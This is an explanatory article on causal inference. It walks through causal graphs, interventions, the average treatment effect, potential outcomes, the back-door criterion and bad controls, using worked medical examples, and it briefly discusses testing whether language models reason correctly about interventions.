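# Average treatment effects, causal graphs, and testing whether language models reason about interventions

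## What a causal graph says about an intervention

A causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects. Each point represents a variable, such as whether a patient takes a drug, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The arrows never form a loop. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what an action would do when they only have records of what people did. They often want to know the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the mean outcome if everyone received a treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did.

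The geneticist Sewall Wright drew early versions of causal graphs, called path diagrams, about a century ago. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Peter Spirtes, with their colleagues, gave causal graphs their modern form in the 1990s. More recently, researchers have also used them to test language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from large bodies of text). A causal graph with the right numbers attached can determine the correct answer to a question about an action, so researchers can ask a model that question and mark its reply.

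### Observing and setting

A variable is any property that can take more than one value, such as a person's age or the state of a light switch. P(X=x) is the probability that X has the value x, which for a population is the share of people with that value. The conditional probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the share of people with Y=y among those with X=x. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of voters in the 2012 US presidential election, about 39% of whom were under 45. Excluding voters under 30 lowers that share to 27% without changing anyone's age.

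If filtering on one variable makes no difference to the probabilities of another, the two are independent. Otherwise they are associated.

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together because hot weather raises both. High sales on a given day therefore predict more crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not change the amount of crime. The conditional probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the probability of crime level y among days when sales happened to be x. Pearl introduced a separate notation, P(Y=y | do(X=x)), for the probability of crime level y if someone set sales to x from outside. Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention.

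### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To calculate with interventions, one needs more than arrows. A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation and a noise term for each variable. The equation for a variable V has the form

V = f(parents of V, U)

where the parents of V are the variables with arrows into V, and the noise term U stands for every other influence on it. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. Anyone who has the equations can draw the graph, by running an arrow into each variable from everything that appears in its equation. Nobody can recover the equations from the graph, which keeps what affects what and discards how, and how much.

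Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invented a medical example in which observing and setting give opposite answers. It has four variables:

- R, natural resistance to a disease. A quarter of patients have it.
- Z, hypertension. It occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in none of the others.
- X, a drug. Doctors give it to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of patients without.
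- Y, survival. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

The arrows run R → Z → X → Y, with one more from R to Y.

If a health official made everyone in this population take the drug, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would, so the ATE is −0.15. In the records, however, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, a difference of +0.42. The records make the drug look beneficial because hypertension is associated with resistance and doctors treat hypertension. As a result, about 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with only about 5% of the untreated ones.

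An intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. X then no longer depends on its parents, so every arrow into X disappears, while the arrows out of X stay. In this example, intervening on the drug removes the arrow from hypertension to the drug.

The same operation has a simple form in probabilities. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. Provided the noise terms are independent of one another, it splits into one factor for each variable, conditional on that variable's parents:

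P(r, z, x, y) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, r)

After the intervention, the factor for X drops out:

P(r, z, y | do(X=x)) = P(r) · P(z | r) · P(y | x, r)

Summing over r and z gives the survival rate, which is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 if everyone takes the drug and 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40 if no one does. For any causal graph, we likewise multiply the probabilities of each variable given its parents, leaving out the factors for the variables that someone has set. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, Robins introduced this formula in 1986, and Spirtes and Pearl each rediscovered it later. The sum above requires figures on resistance. If no one has measured it, the problem of adjustment is to determine whether other variables can be used instead.

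All of this assumes that setting X leaves the system's other equations unchanged, a property that statisticians call modularity or autonomy. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail because a treatment may change how people behave or how they report their symptoms, so that the old equation for Y no longer holds. Pearl and colleagues mention patients who must take a drug against their religious objections, and who might recover differently from willing patients. The model needs to include such side effects explicitly, because the calculation will otherwise still produce an answer, but a wrong one.

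### Which paths carry association

In the drug example, an association arose partly from the drug's own effect and partly through hypertension and resistance. A causal graph shows these routes as paths. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether it carries association depends on which of three ways the arrows meet at each variable along it.

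In a **chain**, A → B → C, A affects C through the middle variable B. For example, a light switch controls a circuit, and the circuit lights a bulb. The switch and the bulb are associated, but among cases where the circuit is closed, the position of the switch gives no further information about the bulb. Filtering on the middle variable blocks the chain. When A is a treatment and C is an outcome, B is a mediator.

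In a **fork**, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, as hot weather is of ice cream sales and crime. A and C are associated although neither affects the other. The association disappears among days with the same temperature, so filtering on B blocks a fork too. A common cause of a treatment and an outcome is called a confounder.

In a **collider**, A → B ← C, filtering on B opens the path between A and C instead of blocking it. Suppose a college gives scholarships for musical talent or for high grades, and the two are unrelated among students at large. Among scholarship holders they are related, because a holder with no musical talent must have high grades.

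Filtering on a consequence of a collider also opens the path, though the resulting association is weaker. Pearl and colleagues show this with two fair coins, which don't influence each other, and a bell that rings if either lands heads. Given that the bell rang, the first coin has a 67% chance of being heads, which drops to 50% if the second coin is known to be heads. In a second version, we have only the report of a witness who always reports a ring when the bell rings, but also reports one half the time when it doesn't. Given a report of ringing, the chance is 57%, and it again drops to 50% if the second coin is known to be heads.

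These rules combine into a test called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A set of variables S blocks a path if one of these holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S; or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S.

If S blocks every path between A and B, then S d-separates them, and A and B are independent given S in any data that a model with this graph can produce, whatever its equations are. If some path stays open, A and B are almost certainly associated given S, since exceptions require numbers in the equations to cancel exactly.

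In the example of Bareinboim and colleagues, two paths connect the drug (X) to survival (Y). One is the direct arrow X → Y. The other, X ← Z ← R → Y, contains a chain and a fork but no collider, so it is open when the data are not filtered on any variable. The gap of 0.42 in the records therefore combines the association from both paths. The intervention removes the arrow from Z to X, which breaks the second path and leaves only the first.

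Independence in data can rule out some graphs, but it often leaves more than one possible. The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply that A and C are independent given B, and neither implies any other independence. Without further assumptions, such as a particular form for the equations, we cannot distinguish the two graphs by passively observing these three variables, however much data we collect. But intervening to set A changes C in the chain and not in the fork.

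### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues link to seeing, doing and imagining. The drug example supplies one of each.

| Level | General form | In the drug example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What is Y like among cases with X=x? | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Intervention | What would Y be if someone set X to x? | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
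| Counterfactual | Given what happened, what would Y have been under another X? | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have lived with the drug? | 2% |

The second and third levels, interventions and counterfactuals, are easy to confuse because both concern things that have not happened. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads instead of tails has an average effect of zero on your winnings. The counterfactual effect of calling tails instead is $10,000, because the coin has already landed tails.

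Counterfactual facts determine interventional ones, and interventional facts determine observational ones because observation is just an intervention that sets nothing, as Ibeling and Icard put it in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). But the causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that for almost every structural causal model, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. A larger sample can't answer these questions, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the lower level.

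In one of their illustrations, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is independent of treatment in the records. The treatment may do nothing, or a quarter of the patients may be people who would recover only if treated but never get the treatment. Both cases produce the same records, but treating everyone would leave recovery at 50% in the first case and raise it to 75% in the second.

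A randomised trial would distinguish these two cases, but its results can still fit different accounts of what would have happened to a given patient had their treatment been different. Suppose half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or half the patients may survive only with it and the other half only without it. The trial's results fit both possibilities. If a treated patient died, the first possibility implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second that the treatment caused the death.

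Bareinboim and colleagues note that their theorem still allows causal inference when data are combined with assumptions. A causal graph states these assumptions compactly. With the right arrows in the graph, observational data can be enough to answer many interventional questions. Counterfactual questions generally also require the structural equations, or at least some of their properties, according to Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

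Evaluators ask whether language models respect these distinctions because a system that recommends a treatment, or acts on someone's behalf, has to predict what the action would do, which is a second-level question. A model that has learned from text only that people who take a drug tend to survive could get the sign of the drug's effect wrong. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, warned that wrong treatment advice can endanger patients, and blamed models' reliance on correlations in their training data. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) calls the distinction between seeing and doing a fundamental barrier for such models. This is a position rather than a measured result, and the hierarchy theorem does not prove it, because text also contains trial reports, textbooks and plain statements about what causes what, which carry information from above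 the first level. Causal knowledge would not be enough by itself either, since correct causal assumptions combined with wrong observed frequencies do not guarantee a correct effect, as *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Whether a given model distinguishes observing from setting therefore has to be tested, and *ACED-Bench* (2026) extends the testing to how language model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

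## The average treatment effect and the quantities mistaken for it

In the previous section's example, the records made a harmful drug look beneficial. Records can also make a beneficial drug look harmful. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug against heart attacks, mostly to people with high blood pressure. X is whether a person takes the drug, Z is whether they had high blood pressure before treatment, and Y is whether they have a heart attack. Half the people have high blood pressure, and 90% of them take the drug, against 10% of the rest. In a population of 10,000, the records look like this:

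| | Took the drug | Heart attacks among them | Did not take it | Heart attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (Z=1) | 4,500 | 180 (4%) | 500 | 35 (7%) |
| Normal blood pressure (Z=0) | 500 | 5 (1%) | 4,500 | 90 (2%) |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 185 (3.7%) | 5,000 | 125 (2.5%) |

Heart attacks were 1.2 percentage points more common among people who took the drug than among people who didn't. This is the naive difference, E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0], where E stands for the mean (here, the share of people who had a heart attack). But within each blood pressure group, heart attacks were less common among people who took the drug.

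The causal graph for this example has three arrows, Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and we assume that the drug and heart attacks have no other common cause. Blood pressure is therefore the only confounder, and within each blood pressure group, the difference in heart attack rates between people who take the drug and people who don't is the drug's effect. If everyone took the drug, the heart attack rate would be 4% in one half of the population and 1% in the other, or 2.5% overall. If no one took it, the overall rate would be 4.5%. The average treatment effect is therefore −2.0 percentage points, while the naive difference is +1.2.

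### Two definitions of the effect

With the do-operator, the ATE is E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]. Many statisticians write it differently, using potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have if they took the drug, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have if they didn't. Everyone has both, whatever they actually do. The effect on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the ATE is the mean of this over the whole population:

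ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 to compare crop varieties. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990, English translation) assigns each plot in a field an unknown potential yield for every variety, though a farmer can sow only one variety there. Neyman pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot with that plot's potential yield written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others.

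According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, Neyman's work went largely unnoticed until the 1970s, when Donald Rubin built a general model on potential outcomes. Neyman had dealt with experiments, and Rubin extended the approach to non-experimental data. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), Rubin advised researchers to randomise whenever possible, but considered carefully controlled non-randomised data a reasonable and often necessary substitute.

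In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl (2009) derives potential outcomes from a structural causal model, where the values of the noise terms describe a person. To find that person's Y(1), we keep their noise terms, apply do(X=1) and solve for Y. The mean of Y(1) over everyone is E[Y | do(X=1)], so the two definitions of the ATE give the same number.

This derivation has two assumptions built into it, which users of potential outcomes usually state separately:

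- **Consistency.** If a person's treatment is x, the outcome we observe is Y(x).
- **No interference.** A person's outcome does not depend on which treatments other people get.

Rubin calls this pair of assumptions the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes it as the assumption that each individual has only one potential outcome under each exposure.

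Consistency is doubtful when one label covers several treatments. Imbens and Rubin (2015) give the example of two aspirin tablets, one fresh and one too old to work properly. Someone who "takes an aspirin" has two possible outcomes, depending on the tablet. Obesity, which Wang and colleagues call an ill-defined treatment, is a harder case. A person can reach a given weight through diet, exercise or illness, and these could have different effects on the heart.

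Interference is common with vaccines. Imbens and Rubin point out that your own dose protects you if no one else has been vaccinated, but is superfluous if everyone else has had a perfect vaccine. Vaccinating one more person in a town can therefore have no effect, even if vaccinating everyone rather than no one would prevent an epidemic. The assumption of no interference is safer for a heart drug, although it could fail if patients shared their pills, as some did in early AIDS trials.

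Researchers disagree about whether consistency is an assumption. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl argues that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals. If a person's X is already 1, replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 changes nothing, so Y(1) must equal the observed Y. This is true within the model, but it doesn't settle whether a model with a single variable for "aspirin" describes the real tablets, which seems to be what worries those who call consistency an assumption.

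### Why we can observe an average but not an individual effect

When someone takes the drug, we observe their Y(1) but not their Y(0). *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. When we flick a light switch on and off, we conclude that we know both outcomes because we assume that the lamp stays the same between the two trials. Holland contrasts this with a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course and can't go back to spend that year on the standard course.

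As the trial example in the previous section showed, we cannot tell from an average effect who benefits and who is harmed. In this population, there would be 450 heart attacks if no one took the drug and 250 if everyone did. The drug might prevent 200 heart attacks and cause none, or it might prevent all 450 and cause 250 in other people.

Averages are easier to estimate because the treated and untreated outcomes can come from different people. By consistency, the mean outcome among people who took the drug equals E[Y(1) | X=1], the mean of Y(1) in that group. The ATE depends on E[Y(1)], the mean of Y(1) among everyone. The two means differ in the records (3.7% against 2.5%) because most of the people who took the drug had high blood pressure.

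Suppose instead that a coin flip decides who takes the drug. The coin has no connection with anyone's blood pressure or anything else about them, so X is independent of Y(1) and Y(0), and

E[Y | X=1] = E[Y(1) | X=1] = E[Y(1)]

The same steps give E[Y | X=0] = E[Y(0)], so the naive difference in a randomised trial equals the ATE. In a trial on this population, about half of each group would have high blood pressure, and the two groups' heart attack rates would be 2.5% and 4.5%.

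The equality holds in expectation, meaning on average over all the ways the coin could fall. Neyman proved the corresponding result for his urns. When two varieties are each sown on some of the plots, the expected difference between their average yields equals the difference between the averages they would have if each were sown on the whole field. In any one trial, chance may still put more people with high blood pressure in one of the groups, which is why *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* notes that randomisation does not guarantee the absence of confounding. This sampling error shrinks as trials get larger.

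### Where the naive difference goes wrong

Without randomisation, we can work out exactly what the naive difference contains. By consistency, it equals

E[Y(1) | X=1] − E[Y(0) | X=0]

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | X=1], the heart attack rate that the people who took the drug would have had without it:

naive difference = {E[Y(1) | X=1] − E[Y(0) | X=1]} + {E[Y(0) | X=1] − E[Y(0) | X=0]}

The first bracket is the effect on the treated, the drug's average effect among the people who took it. The second is the baseline bias, the gap in heart attacks that would exist between the two groups if neither took the drug.

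The rate we added is not in the records, but in this example we can calculate it. Of the people who took the drug, 90% have high blood pressure. Without the drug, their heart attack rate would be 7%, and the rate for the other 10% would be 2%, which makes 6.5% overall. (This uses the assumption that blood pressure is the only confounder, so that untreated people can stand in for treated people with the same blood pressure.) Then:

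- effect on the treated: 3.7 − 6.5 = −2.8 points
- baseline bias: 6.5 − 2.5 = +4.0 points
- naive difference: −2.8 + 4.0 = +1.2 points

The drug helped the people who took it, but they started at so much higher risk that they still had more heart attacks than everyone else.

Removing the baseline bias leaves −2.8 and not the ATE of −2.0. Holland derived the split for a treatment that has the same effect on everyone, in which case the effect on the treated and the ATE are equal. Here the drug lowers the rate by 3 points in people with high blood pressure and by 1 point in the others, and the people who benefit more are also more likely to take it. Among those who don't take it, the average effect would be only −1.2 points. To get from the ATE to the naive difference, we need one more term:

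naive difference = ATE + baseline bias + (share untreated) × (effect on the treated − effect on the untreated)

which in this case is −2.0 + 4.0 + 0.5 × (−2.8 + 1.2) = +1.2.

Following Wang and colleagues, we can also see the error by writing both quantities as weighted averages. The naive difference compares a treated group in which 90% of people have high blood pressure with an untreated group in which 10% do. The ATE weights both sides of the comparison to match the population, in which 50% do. The adjustment formula is the general form of this reweighting.

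The bias can also make a good treatment look bad when nobody is making a mistake. Imbens and Rubin invented four patients who would live for these numbers of years after treatment:

| Patient | With the drug | With surgery | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

On average, surgery adds 2 years. A doctor who knows all these numbers operates on patients 1 and 3 and gives the drug to patients 2 and 4. The surgical patients then live for 6 years on average and the others for 7, so surgery appears to shorten life by a year. The effect on the treated is +5 years, and the baseline bias is −6 years, because without surgery the two surgical patients would have lived for 1 year each, compared with an average of 7 for the others.

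The ATE compares two uniform policies, and the best policy may be neither of them. In this example, surgery for everyone would give an average of 6 years and the drug for everyone would give 4, but the doctor's choices give 6.5.

### Effects on some of the people

The ATE is the right quantity for choosing between giving a drug to everyone and giving it to no one, but few real decisions are like that. A regulator considering withdrawing the drug needs the effect on the treated, since only current users would lose it. A health service that wants to extend the drug to everyone else needs the effect on the untreated, which is less than half as large in the example.

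These two effects are hard to place among Pearl's three levels. Wang and colleagues group the effect on the treated with interventional quantities, but it depends on E[Y(0) | X=1], which is a counterfactual in Pearl's scheme because it concerns what would have happened without the drug to people who took it. We cannot write this term with the do-operator the way we write the ATE, since do(X=0) removes the information about who would have chosen the drug. The difference in level doesn't matter in the blood pressure example, because the graph lets us calculate both effects from the same records.

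A doctor with a particular patient would rather know the average effect in that patient's subgroup, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z=z], called the conditional average treatment effect. It is −3.0 points for patients with high blood pressure and −1.0 for those with normal blood pressure. It is still an average, since people with the same blood pressure can respond differently.

The effect on compliers comes up when people in a trial don't do what the researchers ask. Suppose researchers offer the drug to a random half of a group like this one, and the other half cannot get it. When offered the drug, 60% of people with high blood pressure accept, and 20% of the others do. Suppose also that, within each blood pressure group, people who accept would benefit as much on average as people who refuse. The heart attack rate is then 3.5% among people offered the drug and 4.5% among the rest, so the offer has an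 effect of −1.0 point.

The compliers, who take the drug if offered it and not otherwise, make up 40% of this group. If the offer affects heart attacks only by getting people to take the drug, the whole change of −1.0 points comes from the compliers, so the average effect on them is −1.0 / 0.4 = −2.5 points. This is larger than the ATE because three-quarters of the compliers have high blood pressure. In trials where some people get the treatment even without an offer, the same division works with the difference in uptake between the two halves in place of 40%, provided that nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages. Imbens and the economist Joshua Angrist introduced this quantity to economics in 1994 as the local average treatment effect. Extending it to people who would refuse the drug requires further assumptions, such as the one about equal benefits above.

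### Effects by some of the routes

The drug may prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, or in some other way, such as by preventing clots. We cannot tell which from Z, because Z is blood pressure before treatment. Blood pressure after treatment, M, is a mediator. M(1) and M(0) are the values it would take with and without the drug, and Y(x, m) is the outcome with treatment x and post-treatment blood pressure m.

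The natural direct effect is the effect of taking the drug if blood pressure stayed where it would have been without it:

E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing blood pressure as the drug would, in people who don't take it:

E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The heart attack rate would be 4.5% if no one took the drug and 2.5% if everyone did. Suppose it would be 4.0% if everyone took the drug but their blood pressure stayed as it would be without it, and 2.8% if no one took the drug but their blood pressure fell as much as the drug would lower it. The natural direct effect is then −0.5 points and the natural indirect effect is −1.7. They add up to −2.2, while the ATE is −2.0, because the drug's other benefits are smaller once blood pressure has fallen (0.3 points instead of 0.5). Without that kind of interaction, the two effects would add up to the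 ATE.

Unlike the ATE, both effects are counterfactual quantities. Their definitions combine a treatment with the blood pressure that would have followed from the opposite treatment. We never observe that combination in anyone, so even a perfect trial of the drug cannot measure these effects without more assumptions.

### Which question has which answer

In conversation, people could call any of these quantities "the effect of the drug". The table gives a wording for each that is hard to misread, with its answer in percentage points.

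| Question | Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher was the heart attack rate among people who took the drug than among people who did not? | Naive difference | +1.2 |
| How would the rate differ if everyone took the drug rather than no one? | ATE | −2.0 |
| How did the drug change the rate among the people who took it? | Effect on the treated | −2.8 |
| How would it change the rate among the people who do not take it now? | Effect on the untreated | −1.2 |
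| How would it change the rate among people with high blood pressure? | Subgroup effect | −3.0 |
| How would it change the rate among people who take it only if a trial offers it? | Effect on compliers | −2.5 |
| How would it change the rate if later blood pressure stayed as it would have been without the drug? | Natural direct effect | −0.5 |
| Without the drug, how would the rate change if later blood pressure became what it would have been with the drug? | Natural indirect effect | −1.7 |

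"Does the drug increase risk?" is less clear. "Increase" is a causal verb, so the best reading is about the drug's effect, and the answer is no, because the ATE and the effects in both blood pressure groups are negative. But people also use the question loosely to ask whether people on the drug are at higher risk, and then the answer is yes. It could also mean whether the drug ever gives a heart attack to someone who would otherwise have avoided one, which cannot be determined from the data. A language model that answers yes may have mistaken the naive difference for an effect, or it may have read the question loosely. To find out which, an evaluator should ask whether risk would be higher if everyone took the drug than if no one did.

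The question "How much would the heart attack rate fall if everyone took the drug?" is ambiguous because it doesn't give a starting point. Half the population already takes the drug, and the current rate is 3.1%. If everyone took it, the rate would be 2.5%, which is 0.6 percentage points lower than now. The ATE instead compares that 2.5% with the 4.5% we would see if no one took the drug, a difference of 2.0 points.

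The answer to "Does the drug help once we account for blood pressure?" depends on when blood pressure was measured. Adjusting for blood pressure measured before treatment removes the confounding, but adjusting for a measurement taken after treatment would also remove part of the drug's benefit from the estimate and could make a useful drug look almost useless.

Either group can reasonably be said to benefit more, depending on whether we compare absolute or relative reductions in risk. The drug prevents more heart attacks per person among people with high blood pressure, whose risk falls from 7% to 4%. That is a relative reduction of 43%, compared with 50% for people without it.

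Even "the effect of the drug" is incomplete unless we know the alternative. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and in this example "not taking the drug" has meant taking nothing. If patients who stopped would switch to a different heart drug, the effect could be much smaller or have the opposite sign. Imbens and Rubin make the same point about "she got a good job last year because she went to college", which doesn't specify what she would have done instead. She might have joined the military or an artists' colony.

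## Working out the effect from the graph

In the blood pressure example, we found the ATE of −2.0 percentage points by comparing people with the same blood pressure, then averaging over the population. This worked because blood pressure was the only confounder. In a larger graph, with some variables unmeasured, it is harder to see which comparison gives the effect, or whether any comparison does.

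### What it means for an effect to be identified

An analyst usually has a graph and a set of records. With enough records, the analyst can estimate the probabilities of the observed variables. The analyst does not know the equations or anything about the unmeasured variables. An effect is identified if the graph and the observed probabilities are enough to determine its value without that information.

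Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines what it means for the effect of X on Y to be identified in a graph G. If any two structural causal models with graph G give the same positive probabilities to the observed variables, they must also give the same P(y | do(x)).

"Positive" means every combination of values has a probability above zero. If doctors never gave the drug to anyone with normal blood pressure, the records would contain nothing about how those people respond to it.

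We can also use the definition to prove that an effect is not identified, by finding two models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities but different effects. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking may cause cancer, or a gene may cause both cancer and a taste for smoking, and both explanations can produce the same observed probabilities.

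To prove that an effect is identified, we derive a formula for it that contains only observed quantities. This formula is the estimand.

### The back-door criterion

A back-door path from X to Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X. If it is open, it adds an association between X and Y that is not part of X's effect. Pearl's back-door criterion says which variables we can use to remove that association. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if:

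- no variable in Z is downstream of X; and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect is then identified, and the adjustment formula gives it:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The sign Σ_z means that we add up the terms for all values of z. In the blood pressure graph, the formula follows directly from the factorisation. With the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, the joint distribution is

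P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

Setting X removes the factor P(x | z), which leaves

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) · P(y | x, z)

Summing over z gives the adjustment formula. Its weights P(z) are the 50% population shares we used to compute the ATE in the previous section. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z).

The same derivation works in any graph if Z contains all the parents of X, because the factor that drops out is the probability of X given its parents. For other sets, we need a slightly longer argument. The laws of probability give

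P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x))

Since nothing in Z is downstream of X, setting X does not change the distribution of Z, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Since Z blocks every back-door path, people with the same z have the same distribution of outcomes whether X=x was observed or assigned, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both equations gives the formula.

This means we don't always have to measure the common cause itself. In the first section's example, natural resistance affected both survival and, through hypertension, who got the drug. The only back-door path was X ← Z ← R → Y, and adjusting for hypertension (Z) blocks it. About 24% of patients have hypertension. They all survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Among the other patients, 1.6% survive with the drug and 30.7% without it. Weighting these rates by the shares of patients with and without hypertension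 gives 25% survival if everyone takes the drug and 40% if no one does. We got the same figures earlier using resistance, which the doctors may have no way to measure.

### The same table with one arrow reversed

The same numbers in the blood pressure table could also describe a drug that prevents clots and raises blood pressure as a side effect. Z is now blood pressure measured some time after treatment, and the arrow runs from X to Z. Nothing in the graph affects who takes the drug.

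There are no back-door paths, because no arrow points into X. The effect is therefore the naive difference, and the drug increases heart attacks by 1.2 points. The factorisation confirms this. It is now P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), and setting X removes only P(x), so

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) = P(y | x)

Adjusting for Z would still give −2.0, which now has the wrong sign. A harmful drug would look beneficial, because comparing people with the same blood pressure ignores the harm the drug does by raising it.

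In the original graph, the naive difference was the sum of an effect on the treated of −2.8 points and a baseline bias of +4.0. After the reversal, the data are the same but the two numbers have different meanings. The +4.0 is now the natural indirect effect, the harm the drug does through blood pressure. The −2.8 is the drug's benefit by other routes, at the blood pressure levels it produces.

There are six ways to draw an arrow between every pair of three variables without making a loop. Each of the six graphs fits this table perfectly, since none of them implies any independence that the data could contradict. But they give three different answers:

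| Arrows | What they would mean | ATE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y | Blood pressure affects who takes the drug | −2.0 |
| X → Z, Z → Y, X → Y | The drug raises blood pressure | +1.2 |
| X → Z, Y → Z, X → Y | The drug and heart attacks both affect later blood pressure | +1.2 |
| Any of the three graphs with Y → X | Heart attacks affect who takes the drug | 0 |

Knowing when each variable was measured would rule out some of these graphs, but the table doesn't include those times, and adding more patients wouldn't supply them.

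### Bad controls

A common rule of thumb is to adjust for everything measured before treatment and nothing measured after it. This rule gives the right answer for both versions of the blood pressure example. But in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) use a series of small graphs to show that it can be wrong both about variables measured before treatment and about those measured after it. They call a variable a bad control if adjusting for it increases the bias.

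Mediators are bad controls for the total effect, as the example with the reversed arrow showed. Variables caused by a mediator are also bad controls, because adjusting for them partly adjusts for the mediator.

Colliders cause a less obvious problem. Epidemiologists found that infants of smokers were more likely to die than infants of non-smokers, but that among infants with low birth weight, the infants of smokers were less likely to die. Cinelli and colleagues explain this by treating birth weight as a collider, which is more plausible than smoking protecting small babies. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do other problems, such as birth defects, that also kill infants. Low-weight infants of non-smokers are therefore more likely to have one of those other problems.

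An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose half the mothers smoke, and 10% of infants have a birth defect whether or not their mothers smoke. When the mother doesn't smoke, 20% of infants with a defect die, as do 0.5% of infants without one. Smoking raises each of these death rates by half a percentage point. Low birth weight affects 80% of infants with a defect. Among infants without one, it affects 20% if the mother smokes and 5% if she doesn't. Birth weight itself has no effect on survival.

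The ATE of smoking is +0.5 points, and so is the naive difference. But among low-weight infants, 13% of those whose mothers didn't smoke die, compared with 7% of those whose mothers did. If the mother didn't smoke, something else probably made the infant small, and 64% of these infants have a defect, compared with 31% of low-weight infants whose mothers smoked. Adjusting for birth weight across the whole population gives an estimate of −0.7 points, which has the wrong sign.

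Researchers can make the same mistake without adjusting for anything, if their data include only some people. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, the average height of adult men appeared to fall while childhood nutrition improved. Some of the evidence comes from military records. Cinelli and colleagues explain that taller men may have had better opportunities in civilian life, so the men who enlisted were disproportionately short. Because height is the outcome and it affects enlistment, looking only at soldiers can distort the apparent effect of nutrition.

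None of these bad controls would surprise someone who follows the rule of thumb, since they all come after treatment. M-bias can arise from a variable that comes before it. The name comes from the shape of the graph, in which two unobserved variables, U1 and U2, sit above the other three:

X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y

Z is a collider on the only back-door path, so that path is blocked until we adjust for Z. Z looks like a confounder because it precedes the treatment and is associated with both the treatment and the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues use this graph to ask whether one person's civic engagement makes another person more engaged later. Z is whether the two are friends, and U1 and U2 are their personalities. If altruistic people tend to befriend one another, engaged people tend to have engaged friends even if no one influences anyone. A researcher who studies only pairs of friends would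 mistake this pattern for influence.

M-bias may be small in practice. Suppose all the equations are linear, all the variables have a variance of 1, and each of the four arrows in the M has a strength of 0.5. Adjusting for Z then shifts the estimate by −0.067, according to Cinelli and colleagues' formula. Failing to adjust for an ordinary confounder with two arrows of strength 0.5 shifts it by 0.25. An analyst who can't tell whether Z is a confounder or the middle of an M might reasonably adjust for it to avoid the larger error, but the adjusted estimate would still be biased if Z is the middle of an M.

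A variable can also be both a confounder and a collider. In one of Pearl's graphs, adjusting for such a variable closes one back-door path but opens a longer one. Adjusting for a second variable on the longer path closes it again. Whether a control is good or bad can therefore depend on the other controls. If nobody has measured a suitable second variable, the effect may not be identified.

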